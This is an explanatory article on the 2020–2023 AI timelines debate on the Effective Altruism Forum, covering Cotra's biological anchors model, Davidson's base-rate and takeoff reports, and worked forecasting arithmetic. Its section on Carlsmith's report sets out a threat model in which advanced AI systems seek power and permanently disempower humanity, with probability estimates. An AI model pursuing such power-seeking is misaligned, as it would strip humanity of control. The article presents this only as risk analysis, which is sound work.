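# The AI timelines debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, 2020 to 2023

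## Background: the forum, the funder and the question

AI timelines are beliefs about when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability or influence. Between 2020 and 2023 they became one of the main subjects of argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, a public discussion site. Its writers published estimates, criticized each other's models, and disagreed about whether anyone should move money or change careers because of the estimates. Much of the material came from Open Philanthropy, a funder that had billions of dollars to divide between causes and wanted to know how soon AI might transform the world.

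Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. Most have worked on global poverty, farmed animal welfare, or catastrophes that threaten all of humanity. They usually put advanced AI in the last group.

### The forum and its neighbours

The EA Forum opened in 2014 and relaunched in 2018 with new software and a dedicated team, with support from a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. The software came from LessWrong, an older forum about reasoning where the dangers of advanced AI have long been a staple subject; the launch team thanked LessWrong's developers in *Welcome to the new Forum* (2018). LessWrong also has a smaller sister site, the Alignment Forum, for technical research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. The three sites share many writers. The notice to LessWrong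 readers, *The new Effective Altruism forum just launched*, invited them to post a piece on both sites if it suited both. So a single essay often exists in two or three copies, each with its own votes and its own comments. (The technical tie is now loosening. In June 2026 Etherington (2026), in *EA Forum Update*, announced a move to a new codebase, at a time when the forum had less than one full-time engineer.)

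The debate's central document drew little attention on the EA Forum at first. In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, posted *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), which estimated when transformative AI might arrive, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Cotra asked readers not to spread the key graphics on social media, because the numbers were still in flux and did not yet represent the funder's institutional view. An EA Forum moderator later found the post and copied it there in December with Cotra's permission. It received 35 points and no comments on the EA Forum.

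The debate over the draft report came later, in other posts. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, published a plain-language summary on the EA Forum in August 2021, and critics and reviewers followed over the next two years, some there and some on LessWrong. More than a hundred later posts and comments on the two sites link to the draft. By July 2022 the summaries, responses and rebuttals were so scattered that Aldred (2022) collected them on a single page, *AI timelines by bio anchors*, which earned well over twice as many points as the EA Forum copy of the report.

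Cotra answered questions on the forum in January 2021, in *AMA: Ajeya Cotra, researcher at Open Phil*. She attributed most of the lasting disagreements over timelines to difficult judgement calls connected to dozens of other background assumptions. She expected argument to resolve these disagreements slowly, if at all.

### Why a funder wanted a date

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to GiveWell (2017), it became independent in June 2017. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, by which time it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

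Open Philanthropy's policy, set out in *Worldview Diversification*, was to put significant money behind every worldview it found highly plausible, rather than put everything into the cause it thought best. A worldview here means a set of moral commitments and factual judgements about how to do good. For example, one person wants to help the poorest people alive now, another counts animals too, and a third cares most about the long-run future. The policy leaves open how much money each worldview should get. For the long-run worldview, and for AI within it, the amount depended partly on how soon AI might transform the world.

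In 2019, in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky announced "worldview investigations", a new line of research to examine debatable beliefs that drove the funder's choice of causes and to publish the arguments on both sides. His example was the belief that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036. A year later, in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, he reported that the work was much harder than expected. The questions spanned several academic fields and did not suit the methods of any of them. The team had begun with several questions about AI risk and had dropped all but one: whether there was a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI within a couple of decades. Karnofsky called the investigations crucial for deciding how to split money between long-term and near-term giving, and which causes to choose within the long-term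 share. He thought that share was reasonably likely to exceed half of all available capital.

In a May 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI research podcast AXRP, Cotra explained how the answer would affect funding. If there was a good case that the chance of arrival within 10 to 20 years was in the tens of percent, Open Philanthropy would spend more on AI relative to other catastrophic risks, and more on catastrophic risks relative to everything else. It could also make more specific bets, since today's institutions and methods might well be the ones that mattered. If there was no plausible story for arrival within 30 years, she would favour slower and broader work, such as education, efforts to influence political parties, and programmes for high-school students. The people worth reaching would then be those "whose kids might be AI researchers in 25, 30 years." These choices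 depended on whether the chance of an early arrival was large or negligible, and did not require knowing the year.

### Which event?

"Transformative AI" (TAI) is Open Philanthropy's own term. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed version with three routes, any one of which would do:

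- AI that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that drives such a transition
- AI that could do, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages
- a technology that is itself built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that drives the transition directly

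Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Transformative AI (TAI) is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, and Karnofsky meant it to be the looser term. An AGI would very probably count as transformative, but so might a system that speeds up science enormously while lacking many human abilities.

Cotra's definition was easier to measure, and it may have reversed that order. She took TAI to be software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Her analogy was the Industrial Revolution, when annual growth rose from about 0.1% before 1700 to about 1% after 1850. Today's growth rate is 2–3%, so a tenfold acceleration means 20–30% a year, and an economy that more than doubles in four years. In December 2025, the forecaster Matthew Barnett noted that most economists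 regard even 6% growth as implausible this century. He was commenting on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a post by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025). Barnett's median for TAI in Cotra's sense was about 2045, and he saw no reason to call her original estimate refuted. Someone could consistently expect AGI in the early 2030s and TAI in Cotra's sense a decade or more later.

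More recent forecasts also differ in what they predict. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) cites a median of 2030 from Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and one of 2045 from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI. Kokotajlo was forecasting AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while Erdil was forecasting the full automation of remote work. Ord's own median is 2038, for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. The spread between those years therefore reflects these different definitions as well as real disagreement.

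A commenter told Ord that everybody should adopt a single measurable milestone, because people could argue for years over whether AI "could take over". Ord replied that crisp definitions have problems too. If the milestone is the replacement of 99% of fully remote jobs, forecasters get stuck on the last 1%, some of which may stay human for legal or personal reasons. They also still have to work out how the milestone relates to what they care about, such as the deadline for making AI safe. He is right about these problems, but nobody will be able to cleanly score a forecast that uses his vaguer threshold.

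Forecasters who reason from hardware also use a unit called the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. An AI model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. This total is easy to confuse with a rate, the number of operations per second. A machine that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day.

### Reading a forecast

A well-stated timeline gives a probability for every year: the chance that the event has happened by then. The median is the year at which that chance reaches 50%. It is the number people quote, and it leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. Take two forecasters with these (invented) views:

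| | by 2030 | by 2040 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 15% | 50% | 65% | 85% |
| Second forecaster | 12% | 35% | 50% | 80% |

Their medians are 2040 and 2050, but they give nearly the same probability of arrival by 2030. A funder deciding whether to prepare for an early arrival would therefore get nearly the same advice from both.

A forecaster's median also gets later as years pass without the forecast AI arriving. If 2030 passes without it, the first forecaster must discard the 15% and rescale the remaining probability. The chance of arrival by 2040 becomes (50 − 15) / (100 − 15), or about 41%, so the median moves past 2040 even though the forecaster's views about AI haven't changed. In practice forecasters learn other things in the meantime, and since 2020 most of what they learned has moved their medians earlier.

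Real forecasts are wide and lopsided. In the distribution from Kokotajlo that Ord discusses, the most likely year is 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27%. The median is 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but he still gives a 10% chance that the wait exceeds about 25 years. Ord writes that most people who hear "four years" will take it to mean something like three to five.

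### What people believed before 2020

The public starting point was Karnofsky's May 2016 estimate that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, by 2036. He called that figure moderately robust and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. He wrote that without this belief, AI would probably still have been a focus area for Open Philanthropy, but a lower priority.

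His evidence was thin for a claim that later became so important. A literature review by his colleague Luke Muehlhauser (2016) covered expert surveys and trends in computing. The survey Karnofsky thought most useful implied a 10% chance that AI would be able to carry out most human professions within 20 years, but he suspected that respondents had answered off the cuff. He gave more weight to long conversations with three early-career researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. They had been listing the kinds of reasoning AI could not yet reproduce, and nothing on the list clearly required a long series of breakthroughs. Karnofsky admitted that a case built on undocumented conversations could not be very convincing to outsiders. The worldview investigations were, in effect, an attempt to replace it with evidence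 people could check.

As of late 2026, the 2036 deadline is still ten years away. World growth is far below the rates in Cotra's definition, and a claim of "at least 10%" would be consistent with either outcome. Karnofsky's reasoning can be judged sooner. He thought it was a real possibility that deep learning, plus perhaps one to three further advances of similar scope, would take AI past human performance in a large number of intellectual fields, and much of that has now happened.

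Other people privately expected AI sooner than a 10% chance might suggest. In 2017 Ord ran an exercise with well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied large-scale risks. Each participant drew a curve showing the chance of AGI by each year, without seeing anyone else's. Ord reported the medians eight years later, in the comments on Yudkowsky's post: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of the group was 2034, which was also Ord's own answer. Five of the eight medians fell between 2032 and 2035, which was a bold forecast in 2017. Ord thinks the dates have held up well, but it is early to say so, since only the first has passed. Another commenter, titotal, objected that nobody can call anyone's AGI timelines bad before AGI arrives. The 2038 date Ord gave last March is for a different event, so it does not mean that his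 AGI forecast has moved four years later.

William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, recalled in the same thread that there was a "timelines scare" in 2017, when a couple of leading safety researchers were arguing for five-year timelines and the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero had unsettled people. His impression was that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report later did. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* puts the organisation's median in about 2020 at roughly 30 years away. Another commenter recalls a private talk in 2018 at which people close to the funder took short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep quiet about it, for fear of drawing others into AI. Ord's numbers deserve more trust than these memories because they come from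 curves that people drew at the time, while the memories were offered after events had made short timelines look more plausible.

Little had been published on AI timelines before Cotra's report. She told Filan that the public material was mostly old forecasts that dated AGI by when a computer as powerful as the brain would become cheap, usually between 2010 and 2030. People had split into two camps, one expecting AGI any day and the other expecting it in perhaps 70 years, with too few in between.

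### Chronology, 2020 to 2023

- **2020.** OpenAI introduces its language model GPT-3 (May). Cotra posts her draft report on LessWrong (September), and a moderator copies it to the EA Forum (December).
- **2021.** Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy publishes his first report, on base rates (March). His colleague Joe Carlsmith publishes a report on the risk from power-seeking AI (April). Davidson publishes another report, on whether AI could drive explosive economic growth (June).
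- **2022.** Cotra updates her timelines (August). The forecasting group Samotsvety publishes its first AI forecasts (September). OpenAI releases ChatGPT (November).
- **2023.** Samotsvety updates its forecasts, and Davidson publishes his third report, on how fast AI might advance once it speeds up its own development (both January).

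## Estimates from computing power: Cotra's biological anchors report

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) narrowed the question of when TAI will arrive to the year in which a project could first afford enough computing power to train it. Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model using only the methods of 2020. She then estimated how quickly better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets would make that training affordable.

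### How much compute would it take?

Cotra started from the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence. She put the brain's computation at about 10^15 FLOP per second and assumed that a transformative model would need roughly ten times that, because 2020 designs seemed cruder than the brain.

That figure is the computation needed to run the model. The computation needed to train it also depends on how much data it needs. To estimate that, Cotra introduced the effective horizon length, the quantity she was least sure of. This is the amount of data a model must process, on average, before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. She measured it in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second (three or four words, for a reader). A model that learns by predicting the next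 word gets feedback at almost every word, so its horizon is about one second. If a model could learn a skill only by attempting months-long projects and seeing how they turned out, every data point would take months of computation.

Training compute is then a product of three numbers:

training FLOP = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per horizon) × (number of horizons)

The last number, the amount of training data needed, grows with the number of parameters, the values in the model that training adjusts. Cotra assumed about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, and assumed that the data needed grows as the parameter count to the power of about 0.8. For a horizon of nine hours, multiplying the numbers together gives about 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

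She used this formula for four of her six "anchors", and for the other two she counted the brain's or evolution's operations directly.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a child growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes; horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
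| Medium-horizon network | Horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

Summaries of the report disagree about some of these figures. Epoch AI's 2022 summary swaps the weights for the short and long horizons (15% and 20%) and gives their medians as 10^32 and 10^37. The table uses Cotra's own weights. The difference in medians seems to come from rounding. The three network horizons are a thousandfold apart, so if the middle median is 3 × 10^34, the others should be near 3 × 10^31 and 3 × 10^37.

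The lifetime anchor started from a much lower figure, the roughly 10^24 FLOP that a human brain performs in 32 years. DeepMind had used about a tenth of that to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, at a cost of about $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if 10^24 FLOP were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model. She raised the estimate a thousandfold, because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and then ruled out any amount below what AlphaStar had used.

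At the other extreme, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of our ancestors were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. Together they would have performed 3 × 10^24 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over a billion years.

Cotra presented the weights as judgement calls. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount of computing power or less would be enough, but said she could see how someone might argue for one third instead. She gave a 10% chance that no anchor is high enough, and assumed that in that case TAI would not arrive this century, so her model could not give more than a 90% chance of TAI by 2100.

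### When could someone afford it?

Cotra assumed three trends that would close the gap. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

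The report estimated about an 8% chance of TAI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Her best guess for TAI by 2036 was 18%, with 2% from her conservative inputs and 45% from her aggressive ones. She thought the model probably overestimated the chance of TAI in the early years, because unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation could intervene, and underestimated it in later years, because people would have found other routes to TAI by then.

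A simplified example shows which inputs matter. It uses only the medium-horizon anchor, assumes algorithms improve twofold every 2.5 years, and ignores the model's caps.

1. In 2020 a dollar buys 10^17 FLOP. By 2025 the price has halved twice, so a dollar buys 4 × 10^17, and $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26.
2. The requirement in 2020 is 3 × 10^34 FLOP. By 2025 algorithms have halved it twice, to 7.5 × 10^33.
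3. The project is short by a factor of about 19 million, or 24 doublings.
4. Spending adds half a doubling a year, and prices and algorithms add 0.4 each, for a total of 1.3. The gap closes in about 18.6 years, around 2044.

If algorithms instead improve threefold a year from 2020, with all other assumptions unchanged, the gap in 2025 is 18 doublings. It closes at 2.5 doublings a year, which moves the date to around 2032.

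By contrast, cutting Cotra's medium anchor by a factor of ten would move the original date by less than three years. Much of the criticism was about the anchors, but the date was far more sensitive to the yearly rates.

### Can brain comparisons foresee new methods?

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (December 2021). He argued that evolution and human researchers search for intelligence in such different ways that the computing power used by one is almost no guide to how much the other needs. He also expected new paradigms, with methods too different from those of 2020 to be modeled as a steady yearly gain in efficiency. If deep learning would not succeed until the 2050s, he argued, people would probably find something better first. He offered few dates of his own, and the only one Scott Alexander, a blogger, could point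 to in *Biological Anchors* (2022) was a not entirely serious even-odds bet on 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky (2021) answered that Cotra had never assumed TAI would come from the methods of 2020. On his reading, she had shown roughly when brute force would become affordable if nobody found anything better. A new paradigm would only bring the date forward, so the model's date of 2050 is a soft upper limit. But he added that he and Cotra had also shifted their estimates later, because they thought the burden of proof lay with people who predict something so dramatic. That makes the published median hard to interpret, since readers cannot tell how far the two corrections cancel out.

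In the comments, a sceptic asked what use the evolution figure was if nobody could afford that much computation in any relevant period. Kokotajlo replied with a thought experiment in which all governments ban training runs more than ten times larger than today's, and somebody then proves that a run a hundred times larger would be enough for human-level AI. Kokotajlo argued that the proof should make us expect AI sooner, even though nobody will ever reach a hundred, because ten times may well be enough too, perhaps after another decade of research. The sceptic answered that tenfold reductions in computation are common, but reductions of ten billion times usually require a different kind of algorithm, about which the old bound is uninformative. That seems right about the evolution anchor, but it has a limited effect on a model that gives that anchor a tenth of the weight.

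Another commenter objected that the bottleneck might be suitable training data, which the report barely discusses. Karnofsky thought this objection was stronger than Yudkowsky's. Kokotajlo replied that a company spending $10 billion on a training run could spend a tenth as much paying 2,000 trained people to produce data for five years. Karnofsky mostly sided with the commenter, though he kept his overall estimate.

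In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) found that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had happened. The nearest candidate was the practice, from about 2024, of letting models compute for longer while they answer, but he did not think this was a big enough change. However, Yudkowsky's argument had another branch, which turned out to be right, since deep learning succeeded early and nobody needed to replace it.

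### The same model with earlier dates

Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, kept Cotra's framework but changed her numbers two years after the report. He assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every 1.3 to 1.6 years, and that a transformative model could run on about a third of the brain's computation, where she had assumed ten times as much. He also cut the genome anchor's weight to 1% and the evolution anchor's to 3%. These changes made his estimate earlier, though he also expected chips to improve slightly more slowly than she did, which made it later. His median estimate was 2036.

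He also objected that Cotra had used single values for the rates of progress in chips and algorithms. Using a range for each would have put more probability on both very early and very late dates. His own estimate at the time was about 2041, a little later than his version of the model gave, to allow for wars, pandemics and other disruptions. By December 2023 his median for AGI was 2030 or earlier.

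Cotra had already shortened her timelines by August 2022, when she gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 50% by 2040. She said her earlier figure for 2036 was about 15%.

Her main reason was that she now thought it would be enough for a model to automate most of the work of AI research, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. In 2020 she had instead pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, above all scientific research. She also thought AI research would be easier to learn with short horizons, since so much code is available to train on and a model need not pick up entirely new skills as efficiently as a person does. One reader objected that AI research is limited by computing power as much as by labour, so replacing the researchers might not speed it up many times over, which is still the central question for anyone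 who expects AI research to accelerate itself.

Cotra had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Correcting this brings the date in the worked example forward by about two and a half years.

Cotra described her numbers as volatile and acknowledged the social pressures on them. For two years people had told her that her timelines were too long, and hardly anyone had told her they were too short, although most economists and machine-learning researchers would probably have said so.

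### Letting AI speed up its own development

In Cotra's 2020 model, the rate at which algorithms and chips improve does not depend on how capable AI becomes. Davidson's report of January 2023 removed that assumption. In his model, AI does part of the research on chips and algorithms as it takes over more tasks, so both improve faster. The next generation of AI can then take over more tasks and speed up the research further.

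Davidson measured progress in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computation counts double. According to Coefficient Giving, his best guess was that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times more effective compute than one able to do 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. The model's median for crossing that gap was three years. Without the feedback, it would take about seven years at the 3.6-fold yearly growth that Alexander attributes to both models.

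The new feedback moved the median from the early 2050s to about 2043. But Davidson focused mainly on the speed of the transition, which Cotra's report did not forecast. In his model, AI might take only three years to go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive work to being able to do all of it.

### How the models held up

Alexander concluded that Cotra's model got nearly everything right except the rate of algorithmic progress. He drew on a 2025 review in which John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with data from Epoch AI. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, against the 3.6-fold that Cotra and Davidson expected. (The trends in the worked example, which start in 2025, multiply to only about 2.5-fold.) Both had come close on spending and chip prices but had greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, which was about threefold a year rather than 1.3-fold. That error accounts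 for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in doublings. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, its forecast moved to 2030.

Cotra had warned readers about this input, writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for TAI. Later work found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones like this one. Her adjustment explains less than half of the error, since the worked example still gives about 2039 with the original 16-month figure. The blogger nostalgebraist had pointed out this weakness years earlier, but only as an aside while complaining that the model depended on chip prices continuing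 to fall.

There are two reasons to be careful with Alexander's verdict. First, he scores the 2050s date as a forecast of AGI, but Cotra was estimating when someone could afford to train a model that would transform the economy. Neither her 8% probability by 2030 nor her 2050 median has been tested yet. Second, he judged in early 2026 that AI had barely begun to speed up its own development, so the part Davidson added was still largely untested.

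Alexander also writes that AI's improvement since 2020 came from compute, above all from giant data centres. But better algorithms contributed almost as much, according to the Epoch AI figures he cites. The raw computation available grew about 3.6-fold a year, and the efficiency with which it was used grew about threefold.

GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since then, the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 1.5 × 10^29 operations with 2020 methods. That exceeds the median of the lifetime anchor, but the short-horizon median is almost 70 times higher. At the same growth rate, the largest runs would reach the short-horizon median in about two years and the medium-horizon median in about five.

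Which of those anchors matters depends on the effective horizon length, Cotra's measure of how much experience it takes to get a useful training signal. The newest evidence is easy to misread because the evaluation group METR also measures a "time horizon", by which it means the length of the tasks a model can do, counted in the time a person would need for them. By Alexander's account, models in early 2026 were working through tasks of several hours and were about to reach a day. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* traces the idea of horizons back to Cotra.

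Alexander confuses the horizon of a model's training with the length of the tasks it can complete when he says that METR's results rule out the "seconds" anchor. If anything, the results support that anchor. Models that learned mostly from short-horizon training can now finish work that takes a person hours, as one would expect if skills learned on short tasks transfer well to long ones. Cotra left that possibility open. If it is correct, the anchors that require less computing power deserve more weight than she gave them in 2020.

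## Estimates from base rates and judgement: Davidson, Carlsmith and Samotsvety

Changing one input to Cotra's model can move its forecast by a decade or more. Her colleague Tom Davidson asked what a person could reasonably believe while knowing almost nothing about how AI works. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded AI research, and has since learned only how much effort goes into the field each year and that nobody has built AGI. He asked how likely this person should think it is that AGI will arrive by 2036. Davidson added to the usual definition of AGI a requirement that it cost no more than a human doing the same work.

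### Laplace's rule and Davidson's repair

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only how often it has risen before. Under his rule of succession, they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, and the fraction of successes is the probability that the next attempt succeeds. After *n* failures and no successes, that probability is 1/(*n* + 2).

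If each year of AI research is one attempt, 64 attempts had failed by the end of 2020, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1/66. The chance of at least one success in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is 1 − (65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81), which simplifies to 1 − 65/81, or about 20%.

But the same rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of AI research and 91% in the first ten. If each month counts as an attempt instead of each year, the ten-year figure becomes 99%. Davidson argued that a rule this optimistic at the start is still too optimistic after 64 years without AGI.

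He fixed this by keeping the one imaginary success and adding many more imaginary failures. With 299 imaginary failures, the chance of success in the first year is 1/300, and after *n* actual failures it is 1/(300 + *n*).

1. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/364.
2. The chance of failing 16 more times is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 363/379.
3. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379 = 16/379, or about 4%.

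The answer depends mostly on the 1/300, which Davidson based on history. He listed eleven ambitious goals that scientists had set for their fields and reached, with a median wait of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he assumed a lower chance of success, 25% in a century, which corresponds to 1/300. He also looked at notable mathematical conjectures, which each have about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled each year, though he doubted that settling a conjecture is much like building AGI. He called all these arguments fairly weak and thought reasonable people could differ by a factor of three or more. Ths chance of AGI by 2036 is 9% with 1/100 and 1.5% with 1/1000.

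A calendar year may also be the wrong unit for counting attempts, because AI research has grown unusually fast. Davidson estimated that it grew about 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research as a whole. If each 1% increase in all the AI research done so far counts as an attempt, a year contains about two and a half times as many attempts as it would in an ordinary field. The 64 years of failure then count as about 160 failed attempts and the next 16 years as about 40 new ones, which gives a probability of 40/499, or 8%.

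Counting by the compute of the largest training run gives about 15%, partly because Davidson gave half the weight to versions that count failures only from the recent point when computers could roughly match the brain. He split the rest of the uncertainty between two spending scenarios, in which the largest run by 2036 costs $100 million or $100 billion. The first has proved too low, since spending has stayed close to Cotra's forecast, which reached $1 billion in 2025.

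Davidson combined the three counts, allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 was only 20%.

He warned that these were not his all-things-considered probabilities, since they leave out how good AI is and how fast it is improving. That omission matters a great deal by late 2026. If the year ends without AGI, the calendar-year version will include 70 failures, with ten years to go, which gives 10/379, or 2.6%. The estimate will have fallen by more than a third during six years of very fast progress, because each year without AGI counts as a failure regardless of how much AI improved.

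The calculation is more useful against the view that decades of failure make AGI unlikely any time soon. Those 64 failures lower the yearly chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/364. Anyone who used this kind of evidence to put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have thought AGI would be extremely hard before anyone had tried to build it.

### In defence of Laplace

Nuño Sempere, a co-founder of the forecasting group Samotsvety, defended the original rule in the comments on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, Davidson's forum post of March 2021. Sempere pointed out that the Dartmouth organisers had expected a significant advance from ten people in one summer, so at least some people had been optimistic about the first year. He also showed that after six decades it hardly matters whether an attempt is defined as a day or a year.

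His best objection was that Davidson might be counting the same evidence twice. People know that AGI is an ambitious goal partly because 65 years of work have not achieved it. A low starting probability may therefore already reflect the failures that the formula then counts.

Davidson replied that the early optimism justified a higher starting figure, but not one as high as 50%. Even his examples of quick and dramatic technological progress had taken more than 50 years on average. He also showed that a higher starting figure can lead to a lower forecast. Suppose someone in 1956 gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise uses Laplace's rule. Under the rule, 64 straight failures are so surprising that by 2020 this person should be more than 90% sure that AGI is impossible, and should give it less than a 2% chance by 2036. If the first-year chance is 1/100 instead, the chance of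 AGI by 2036 is about 6%.

He partly conceded the point about double counting, saying that if his knowledge of the failures had influenced his starting range, the range was too conservative. It is hard to see how anyone choosing that range in 2021 could have ruled out that influence.

### Carlsmith's six premises

A month after Davidson's report, another colleague, Carlsmith (2021), used a timeline as one step in a longer argument. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* estimates the chance that by 2070 AI systems will have permanently taken power from humanity, with catastrophic results for its long-term future. Carlsmith was concerned with what he called APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could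 gain by acquiring power over people.

Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
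| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's probability for the first premise was his own forecast, based on Open Philanthropy's other investigations and on expert opinion. He offered no argument for it and invited readers to substitute their own. Raising it to 100% would increase his overall estimate only to about 8%. In May 2022 he added that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, so he had probably become more pessimistic about some of the later premises too.

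He asked readers not to put too much weight on the numbers. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and his low and high inputs gave results from 1% to 40%. Even so, the 5% estimate became well known, and Yudkowsky later alleged that it had steered Open Philanthropy's funding.

### Does multiplying understate the risk?

Critics of this method call its typical error the multiple-stage fallacy. Rating premise 5 properly means imagining a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage and people have failed to prevent it. Anyone who doesn't fully imagine that world will treat the premises as more independent than they are. People also hesitate to give very high probabilities, and multiplying the premises compounds the effect. Six premises at 95% multiply to 74%, while six at 80% multiply to 26%.

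Carlsmith had discussed this problem in the report, where he answered that an argument with few premises can also mislead, by hiding how many things have to go wrong. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and got about 5% again. He admitted that this was weak evidence, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also agreed that his figure was a lower bound, since AI could cause a catastrophe of this kind even if one of the premises were false.

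Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, reached 77% with three premises of his own. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021), he called that figure a bit low, partly because he had not fully corrected for the fallacy. But he thought the gap between 5% and 77% was too large for method to explain and had to reflect real disagreement about AI.

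Better evidence came in 2023, when Open Philanthropy paid for reviews by 21 superforecasters, people with proven records in forecasting tournaments. Carlsmith (2023) reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that their overall estimate was 1%. Multiplying their median answers to the six premises gives only 0.2%. Combining medians taken across different people could explain some of the difference, but it is in the direction the critics predicted.

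The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be possible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of AGI by then. The definitions differ, and Carlsmith left open whether they differ enough to justify the gap.

Open Philanthropy had already asked a dozen other people to review the draft. Carlsmith (2021), in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, published their probabilities, including these:

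| Reviewer | APS systems possible by 2070 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | over 77% |
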